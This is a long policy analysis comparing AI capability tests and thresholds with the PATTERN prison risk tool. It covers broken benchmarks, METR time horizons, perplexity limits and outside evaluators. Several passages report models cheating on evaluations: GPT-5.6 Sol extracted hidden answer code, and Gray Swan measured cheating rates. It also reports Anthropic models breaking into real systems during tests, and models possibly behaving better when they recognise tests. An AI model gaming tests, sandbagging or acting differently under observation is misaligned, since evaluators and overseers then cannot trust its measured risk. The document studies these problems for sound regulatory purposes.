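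No rule requires a company to join the framework, and Just Security argued that the courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. But the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to stop Anthropic, so it did not need a new statute. OpenAI may plausibly have complied out of fear, but the sequence of events does not prove it. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

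"Licensing" describes what happened to these two companies in June and July fairly well, but it fits the framework less well because a licensing law would normally include published criteria and a way to appeal. Members of Congress have introduced at least two bills in this area, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

### The rules side by side

The table applies the same questions to each rule. "Coverage" means which models the rule applies to, and "danger level" means the capability threshold.

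| Rule | What it measures | Who sets the threshold | Who can change it | How often to recheck | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN (First Step Act) | Risk of rearrest or return to custody | Attorney General | Attorney General | Every year by law; latest published review August 2024 | The tool and its yearly review |
| EU AI Act | Training computation, then systemic risk | Coverage: EU legislators. Danger level: not fixed | Coverage: Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | No fixed interval | Summary of training data, but no test results |
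| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Four named risks | Company | Company | Framework yearly; top models about every six months | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| California SB 53 | Training computation, then catastrophic risk | Coverage: legislature. Danger level: company | The same bodies | Framework yearly; new report for each new model | Framework and summary of results |
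| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California; state regulator can add rules | As in California | As in California |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capabilities | NSA director | NSA director | No fixed interval | Nothing |
| Commerce letter of 12 June | No published measure | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | No schedule | Nothing |

Congress ordered the government to build a single tool that reports its result as one of four risk levels. The European and state laws don't specify a test or how to report its result. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model has to act on it under the EU Act and has to follow its own framework in California, but there is no official scale for comparing its model with a competitor's.

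The executive order most resembles PATTERN, because officials build the test and set the threshold. But it covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not count as a covered model. Its benchmark is also classified, so outsiders cannot make even simple checks like the ACLU's, which used PATTERN's published points to work out that men under 26 cannot reach minimum risk. There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since details of a cyber test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it, but that does not explain why the framework's rules on confidentiality and access should be secret too.

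### Should the law name the tests?

A law that named the tests would make results comparable. If two companies use different questions, give their models different tools and allow different amounts of time, a reader cannot tell whether the model with the lower score is safer. A fixed test also makes trends visible. The consultants could detect the growing gap between Black and white men because they applied the same PATTERN points table to six years of releases.

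Naming the tests in advance would also stop companies from choosing favourable ones. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five reasonable tests has an independent 80 percent chance of revealing this. If the law names one test, the reported result will reveal the danger 80 percent of the time. If the company instead runs all five and reports only the most reassuring result, that result will reveal the danger only when all five tests do, which is about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), even though the company has falsified nothing. Real tests overlap, so the difference would probably be smaller.

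SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter the crudest version of this. Proving that a company had misled anyone by never developing a demanding test would be much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that high-stakes AI decisions should rest on verifiable evidence, but results from a test that only one company uses are hard to verify.

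The main argument against naming the tests is that they age quickly. Even the EU's coverage threshold, a single number, soon looked out of date. In a statement on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, and warned that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon cover more than the most advanced models. A list of test questions would probably age faster. A company required to run an obsolete test could also pass it and truthfully report that it had met the legal standard.

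Officials have also been slow to write technical standards. In the July 2026 amendments, the EU acknowledged that standards for high-risk AI systems, a separate category under the Act, were late and that the delay had made compliance more burdensome than expected. If the EU had tied its evaluation duty to an official test, companies might not have had to evaluate their models until the test was finished. The Code's "state of the art" requirement at least becomes more demanding as methods improve, although companies have considerable room to argue about what it means.

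These objections count against writing a particular test into a statute, but much less against letting a regulator choose a common set of tests and replace them when they stop being useful, while companies continue to run their own. Tech Policy Press similarly recommends that regulators use any threshold as a first screen, add evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and have the authority to update the criteria. Congress took roughly this approach with PATTERN.

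However, a regulator would have to work much faster than the Justice Department, which took about sixteen months to replace PATTERN's faulty weights. In that time, an AI company could release several new models, all tested with a method the regulator already knew was faulty.

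## How AI capability tests and thresholds go wrong and get revised

Few legal duties depend on a particular AI test yet, but the tests already contain mistakes and go out of date. Developers and outside researchers documented several cases in 2025 and 2026, and many of the faults resemble those the consultants found in PATTERN.

### Broken tasks in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have widely used to compare their models. In each problem, the model gets a bug report from one of 12 open-source software projects and must write a fix, which hidden tests then check. The results also mattered for safety, because OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete programming tasks unaided as a key component of the company's "Medium" risk level for autonomous models.

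OpenAI had created this set to correct an older one. Three engineers checked each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were causing the slowdown.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 82 of the problems (59.4 percent) had serious flaws. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the hidden tests demanded details that the problem didn't specify, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for additional features, as with one problem that described a single bug but had tests covering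 three.

If nobody could pass those 82 problems and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best model's score. The true maximum could be different, because a programmer could guess some of the missing details, and OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 usually solved.

Another error, which researchers call contamination, pushed scores up. The problems and their solutions are public, so models can be trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one case, its reasoning included a setting that appeared in the software's release notes but not in the problem. OpenAI tested models from three companies and found that all of them could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes.

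Flawed tests lowered the scores while contamination raised them, so the totals could look plausible even though both errors were large. Errors in PATTERN's weights also cancelled out for some prisoners.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review with human supervision had found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers had found 249. Meanwhile, the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

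A score of 80.3 percent means passing 587 tasks, but by these counts only 482 to 531 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 to 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, but the engineers considered that the main fault in only about 69 tasks. In others, the model may have guessed unstated requirements or seen the code in training.

OpenAI did not publish corrected scores in either audit, so readers cannot tell how much each model's score would have changed. The PATTERN consultants did better by counting how many people changed risk level. But OpenAI could drop a faulty benchmark as soon as it understood the problem, while BOP could not easily drop PATTERN's faulty weights.

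The direction of an error also matters more for safety than for marketing. A test that marks correct answers wrong makes a model look less capable, so a company could miss that it had crossed a capability threshold. Contamination inflates scores, so it could instead trigger safeguards too early, which is usually the less serious mistake.

### Why a fixed test stops working

The consultants could apply the same PATTERN points table to six years of releases because people leaving prison still had a wide range of scores. AI models improve until nearly all of them get nearly everything right, which is called saturation. A simple model of test results shows why this makes a test less useful:

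share of questions solved = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

The table applies this formula to four imaginary models and two tests, an old one with a difficulty of 0 and a new one with a difficulty of 4.

| Model | Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| D | 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

Ability rises by the same amount at each step from model A to model D. On an old test with 100 questions, B gets 38 more right than A, but D gets only about two more than C. A few mistakes in the answer key could easily hide that two-question difference. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Scores on MMLU stall near 93 percent because about 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors.

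The new test separates C from D but barely separates A from B. Comparing A with D requires both tests and at least one model, such as B or C, whose results on both are informative. The research group Epoch AI uses this approach in its Capabilities Index, which jointly estimates the abilities of many models and the difficulties of many benchmarks on a single scale. Exam boards use the same statistical method, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different papers.

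The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the method does not require every model to take every test. Anthropic has its own version, which includes internal benchmarks, for evaluations under its safety policy. Linking the tests also makes long trends visible. Epoch AI found that the best index score began rising nearly twice as fast around April 2024, a change that would be hard to detect with tests that saturate after a year or two.

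The index relies on benchmarks that link one generation of models to the next, so if a linking benchmark is contaminated, the newer generation can look too strong on the whole scale. The units also have no natural meaning, so a ten-point gain need not have the same practical effect at the top as at the bottom. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. The index can rank models well without showing whether any of them has crossed a particular threshold, and PATTERN's AUC has the same limit.

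### METR's changing measure of time

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, measures ability in units that are easier to understand. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In its usual form, METR's method fits a curve to a model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent.

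METR has changed its tasks and calculations as models improved. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the first two versions of the time-horizon measure.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First version, mostly tasks of 8 hours or less | Best model at about 1 hour |
| January 2026 | Tasks of 8 hours or more rise from 14 to 31; faulty tasks changed or removed | New estimates mostly within the old margins of error |
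| By March 2026 | Correction of a mistake in the curve fitting | Recent models' horizons fall by up to 20% |
| November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks | Best public models at up to 27 hours |

In the January update, METR (2026) fixed or removed tasks with confusing wording, scoring errors or loopholes that models had exploited. It recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 earlier models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the rest and others no longer worked easily with the testing software. PATTERN is easier to recheck because old prison records remain available for rescoring.

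The correction that METR (2026) reported in March involved regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following a few results too closely. The correction affected older models' estimates much less than those of the newest models. The newest models had succeeded at most of the available tasks, so their estimates depended more on the assumptions behind the curve.

Suppose a model completes 80 percent of eight-hour tasks, and METR has no tasks longer than that. If the curve's slope, b, is 2, the horizon is 16 hours, and if b is 2/3, it is 64 hours. The two curves predict success rates of 94 and 86 percent on four-hour tasks, which are hard to tell apart with only a few tasks. Real estimates had a similar problem. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

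The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

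Someone forecasting progress can tolerate this uncertainty, because a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress at METR's latest estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months. But a rule that required stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours would need an accurate measure of the horizon itself, and the same uncertainty could determine whether a model needed those safeguards.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

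In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reported that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Longer tasks are hard to find, and now there is the added problem that many important kinds of research have no answer that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Some newer models were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expected trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

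Adding tasks that need human judgement makes the test more relevant but somewhat less consistent. Two experts can disagree about whether a research plan is good, and their standards may rise as models improve. BOP's staff and software often reached different results even on the simpler facts in a prison record.

### Thresholds that move, and thresholds that do not

The computation limits in the European and state laws stay the same while the technology changes. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Within 18 months, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

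These costs are for running models, so they don't directly measure how fast a training limit becomes outdated. But better methods also reduce the computation needed to train a model with a given ability. If that computation fell by two-thirds each year, a dangerous ability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 7 × 10²⁵ next year, below California's threshold, and would fall below the EU's within three years.

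Cheaper chips also let more companies train ordinary models above the compute limit. A fixed limit can therefore cover models that are no longer unusual while missing smaller ones with abilities that once required enormous computation. Raising the limit would exclude more of the ordinary models but still miss the smaller ones, and lowering it would cover even more ordinary models.

Companies can revise their own rules more freely. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety criticised this decision in November, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. But a promise to pause is most useful under strong competitive pressure, which is also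 when a company has the most reason to drop it.

In 2022 the Justice Department moved the cut point between low and medium risk but did not change the consequences of each level. Anthropic's revision changed what would happen after a model crossed a threshold. Rescoring old models could not measure the effect of that kind of change, which would appear only in what the company did next.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a company's threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models from mid-July posed low catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. Anyone with a prisoner's record and PATTERN's points table can calculate whether he has 40 points, but how much a model speeds up research has to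 be estimated, and careful people can disagree about the estimate.

### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a threshold that would at least be a plain number. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should track their models' perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the measure. A company would not pass a limit until it could show adequate safeguards.

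Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to guess the next word or word fragment. If p is the probability that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss, which is lower when predictions are better, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the correct fragment of text (a geometric average) rose from 37 to 47 percent.

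This measure avoids some of the faults of ordinary benchmarks. It has no answer key that could contain errors, and no maximum score that models eventually approach. OpenAI calculates it on internal code kept out of training. It also captures improvements in training methods that a limit on computation would miss.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but gave three objections to using it as a limit. Loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for good answers. Developers can change the number through their choice of training data or test format. And a limit on pretraining would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

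The table shows Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Mowshowitz still considered perplexity useful as one measure among several.

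Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. The study covered 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, their scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. A limit might therefore slow progress by about half at most, which could still be worthwhile. Ivanov was unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies' models, especially if a limit pushed all their effort into later stages of training.

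Companies measure loss on their own code, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Ivanov found that the choice between code, web pages and other text made little difference to the main result after adjusting for the different ways models split text into fragments. A shared collection of text written after the models' training ended might therefore make the numbers comparable, if developers agreed to let someone test their models on it. But it would not stop a company from deliberately making its model worse at prediction. Ivanov gives the absurd but valid example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

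The more serious weakness is that nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at a given loss. The consultants can use past releases to estimate the chance of reoffending at a PATTERN score of 40, but no comparable estimate exists yet for a loss of 0.70. Developers could still stop and check at that loss, provided they also test what the model can do.

### Catastrophes leave too little data

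PATTERN's consultants can validate the tool by waiting three years and counting who reoffended. This method doesn't work for an AI capability threshold for biological weapons, because attacks are rare and society cannot let them happen in order to gather data.

A record without disasters is weak evidence of low risk. Suppose companies release 20 highly capable models and none causes a catastrophe. If each release had the same independent chance p of causing one, the probability of this record would be (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 14 percent. At the usual 95 percent level, the record is therefore compatible with a risk of about one in seven per release. The true risk could be far lower, but 20 releases without a catastrophe are not enough to establish that.

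Researchers can measure some of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes trials in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model and some without. The difference in their success rates is called the model's "uplift". If 5 of 50 people succeed without the model and 15 of 50 with it, the model has tripled the success rate. The trial would not show how many people would attempt a real attack, or whether they would fail at a step the simulation left out.

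Trials of ordinary work face fewer ethical limits. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with one task, and it compared two models, so it does not show how much either helps compared with no AI.

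Random assignment still gives this small trial an advantage over the PATTERN data on prison courses, which people chose to take. A fixed task also avoids a problem METR (2026) found in an earlier trial of software developers, where changes in how participants chose and carried out their tasks complicated the results.

Incident reports are closer to real harm. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

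These incident reports show that some dangers are real, but regulators cannot calculate a false negative rate from them. The reports omit attacks that nobody detected and rarely show how many people tried to misuse a model without success, whereas PATTERN's data cover both the people who reoffended and those who did not. Cyberattacks may eventually be common enough for regulators to test whether models above a threshold cause more harm than models below it. For biological weapons, they will probably have to rely on uplift trials and expert judgement.

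### When the subject can exploit the test

A prisoner can lower his PATTERN score by completing courses and staying out of trouble. Even if he does so only for the credits, he has still completed the courses. An AI developer can raise a benchmark score by training on very similar problems, but the model may improve much less at other work.

Developers want high scores on programming benchmarks because those attract customers, but low scores on tests of dangerous abilities because high ones could require costly safeguards. The two kinds of test can measure overlapping skills, since a model that is good at finding software bugs can use that skill to repair a program or attack it. A prisoner's incentive is simpler because a lower PATTERN score is always better for him.

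Models can exploit tests without instruction from the developer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that evaluators used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, but concluded that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. Cheating usually raises a score, whereas deliberate underperformance could make a dangerous model look safe.

How often models cheat varies greatly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

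Evaluators should not simply subtract these rates from benchmark scores, because models may cheat more or less often on other tasks. But cheating makes comparisons less trustworthy, since two models that pass the same number of programming tasks may differ considerably in programming ability if one often cheats. Evaluators also have to decide how to count a pass obtained by cheating. Counting it as a failure gives a better estimate of programming skill, but finding a way around the test may itself be a dangerous ability. A safety evaluation should therefore report cheating separately.

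A model's beliefs about its situation can also affect its behaviour. In Anthropic's four incidents, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. Conversely, a model could behave more carefully because it recognises a test. PATTERN is less exposed to this problem because it draws on years of records, so a prisoner cannot change much of his score by behaving well on the day of assessment.

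If prisoners take courses only for the points, later reoffending data should show it, and the consultants can give courses less weight. Evaluators of catastrophic AI risks cannot wait for outcome data, so they have to look for gaming directly, by examining how a model reached its answers and giving it new tasks that neither it nor its developer has seen.

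## Who checks AI evaluations, and with what access

NIJ's consultants found PATTERN's coding errors because they had access to the original developers' data and code. Outside testers of frontier AI models rarely get that much access. They usually need the developer's consent to use a model before its release, and a contract or a government order may limit what they can publish.

### The outside testers

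The US government's main AI testing unit, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with companies and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

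The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need this version to measure what someone could do after getting past the model's refusals, because a model that refuses every question about pathogens can look ignorant of them.

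The center has less freedom to publish. In June the administration told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out the new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let the center publish its research where possible. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House had already removed the center's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job.

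NIST's publication list includes later assessments of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, all from Chinese companies. Earlier, in late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone who relies on the center's recent reports will therefore learn more about the dangerous abilities of Chinese models than about those of American models, which are generally more capable.

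The British government founded and funds the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models before and after release. AISI had tested over 30 models when it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data, and works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under broader agreements between those companies and the government.

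Government testers sometimes have to work quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let people download it by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published between those dates, so UK AISI and CAISI apparently had less than eleven days. Their preliminary finding was that Kimi K3 was well behind the best recent models at cyber tasks.

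METR, the nonprofit evaluator, accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free access and usage. The list in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows how much METR depends on their cooperation. Developers took part in twelve of the fifteen evaluations listed. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and test.

Other private evaluators may take the developer's money. OpenAI has said that it offers to pay all its outside assessors and that payment never depends on the result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic in 2025 not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published that advice when it released the finished model. Evaluators invited by a developer can therefore reach unfavorable conclusions, but the developer still decides whom to invite.

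| Tester | Who pays | Access to unreleased models | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | US government | Voluntary agreements | What the administration allows |
| AISI (UK) | UK government | Voluntary agreements | Publishes some results, shares others privately |
| METR | Donors, with free access from developers | Developer's invitation | Developer may be able to block findings based on confidential information |
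| Commercial evaluators | Often the developer | Developer's invitation | Depends on the contract |

No American or British law guarantees any of them a minimum amount of time with a model.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and was unusually frank about the terms. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, and the models' raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). It also provided a setup guide and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR did not report how long it had the model.

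METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
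|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

A simplified example shows how the scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if METR discards those attempts and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. Using METR's curve with a slope of 1, the horizon is

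16 hours × successes/failures,

which gives about 11, 32 and 64 hours. The model did exactly the same thing in all three cases. On the real tasks the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of more than 20, partly because discarding or reclassifying attempts left METR with little information about the longest tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own test results, which an outside evaluation would ideally check.

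OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR understood informally that they were checking for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", though it called the exercise an excellent step forward.

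After an earlier evaluation for OpenAI, Sato of METR listed what the public version left out, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist. Sato said none of these cuts affected the conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for that, but with the list they at least know what to ask about.

### What the laws require

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring an outside test. A company that signs it must have qualified independent evaluators test its model in addition to its own tests. The company is exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already shown to be acceptable, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. The company chooses the evaluator, and the AI Office sees the evaluator's report.

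The EU AI Act itself gives the Commission a stronger power. The Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's information is not enough to judge compliance or if a systemic risk needs investigating. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. None of the private evaluators has a comparable right. The Commission will need skilled people to use this power well, and METR already gives the AI Office technical help.

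California's SB 53 requires large developers only to disclose their use of outside evaluators. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and the safeguards against it. When the developer releases a new model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill.

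New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's text, so it does not require an independent audit either. The state's financial regulator might add an audit requirement through its rulemaking power, although companies would probably argue that this goes beyond what the legislature agreed to.

The First Step Act required a validation every year, which made it stricter on paper than either state law. But it let the Justice Department choose the validators and did not specify whether they had to recheck the code. NIJ's consultants reviewed the code anyway. An AI law that required an "independent evaluation" without specifying what the evaluator must receive could just as easily produce a much shallower check.

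### Rerunning the developer's own evaluation

An outside evaluator who runs a new test on a model can find abilities that the developer missed, but the new test does not show whether the developer scored its own test correctly. To check the scoring, an auditor needs the tasks, the grading code and the transcripts (the full records of what the model wrote and did).

Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 25 percent of 200 dangerous tasks, and reports that its new model solved 40, or 20 percent. An auditor reads the transcripts and finds that the grading code rejected twelve correct answers because of their format. The correct score is 52, or 26 percent, so the developer should have applied the safeguards. A second evaluator using different tasks might get 18 or 30 percent, and neither result would reveal the grading error.

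This kind of audit does not require running the model again, so it is cheaper than a new evaluation and can be done even after the developer has withdrawn the model. The consultants did something similar when they compared PATTERN's code with the published definitions.

No frontier developer appears to have given an outsider everything needed for such an audit of its safety tests, though METR has had fairly deep access of other kinds. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. It had more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

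Access to documents and staff lets a reviewer test the developer's argument. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but disputed several steps in Anthropic's reasoning. METR was mainly concerned that the model might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests and behaved better because of it. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

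Two months later, METR (2026) was more critical. Anthropic had argued in a report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR did not think the report adequately supported this. METR later published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix on the differences.

These reviews are good evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still criticise it in public, but weaker evidence that the underlying numbers are right. A reviewer who reads only a developer's summary of its test results cannot find a mistake in the grading code. Similarly, GAO did not rerun PATTERN, so it could not have found a mistake in the tool's code.

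Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Transcripts from testing a model on biological weapons could contain dangerous instructions, and its raw chain of thought could help a competitor copy it. But an auditor could read the files on the developer's premises and publish only the corrected scores. NIJ's consultants likewise worked with confidential arrest records and published only totals.

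### Proposals for accredited auditors

Several groups want to make these voluntary arrangements more like financial auditing. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote independent audits of frontier companies. The institute proposes a scale of assurance levels, from one resembling today's limited outside testing to one that would give rival countries enough confidence to rely on the results in a treaty.

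California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get some protection in court if someone sued over harm from their models. Supporters thought private bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature. One objection is that developers would look for the most lenient certifier, since any certificate would offer the same legal protection.

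Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that Congress should make third-party evaluation mandatory, using METR's findings at the four companies as its main evidence. In its GPT-5.6 report, however, METR supported trying out third-party evaluation methods for now without the "additional friction" of formal oversight.

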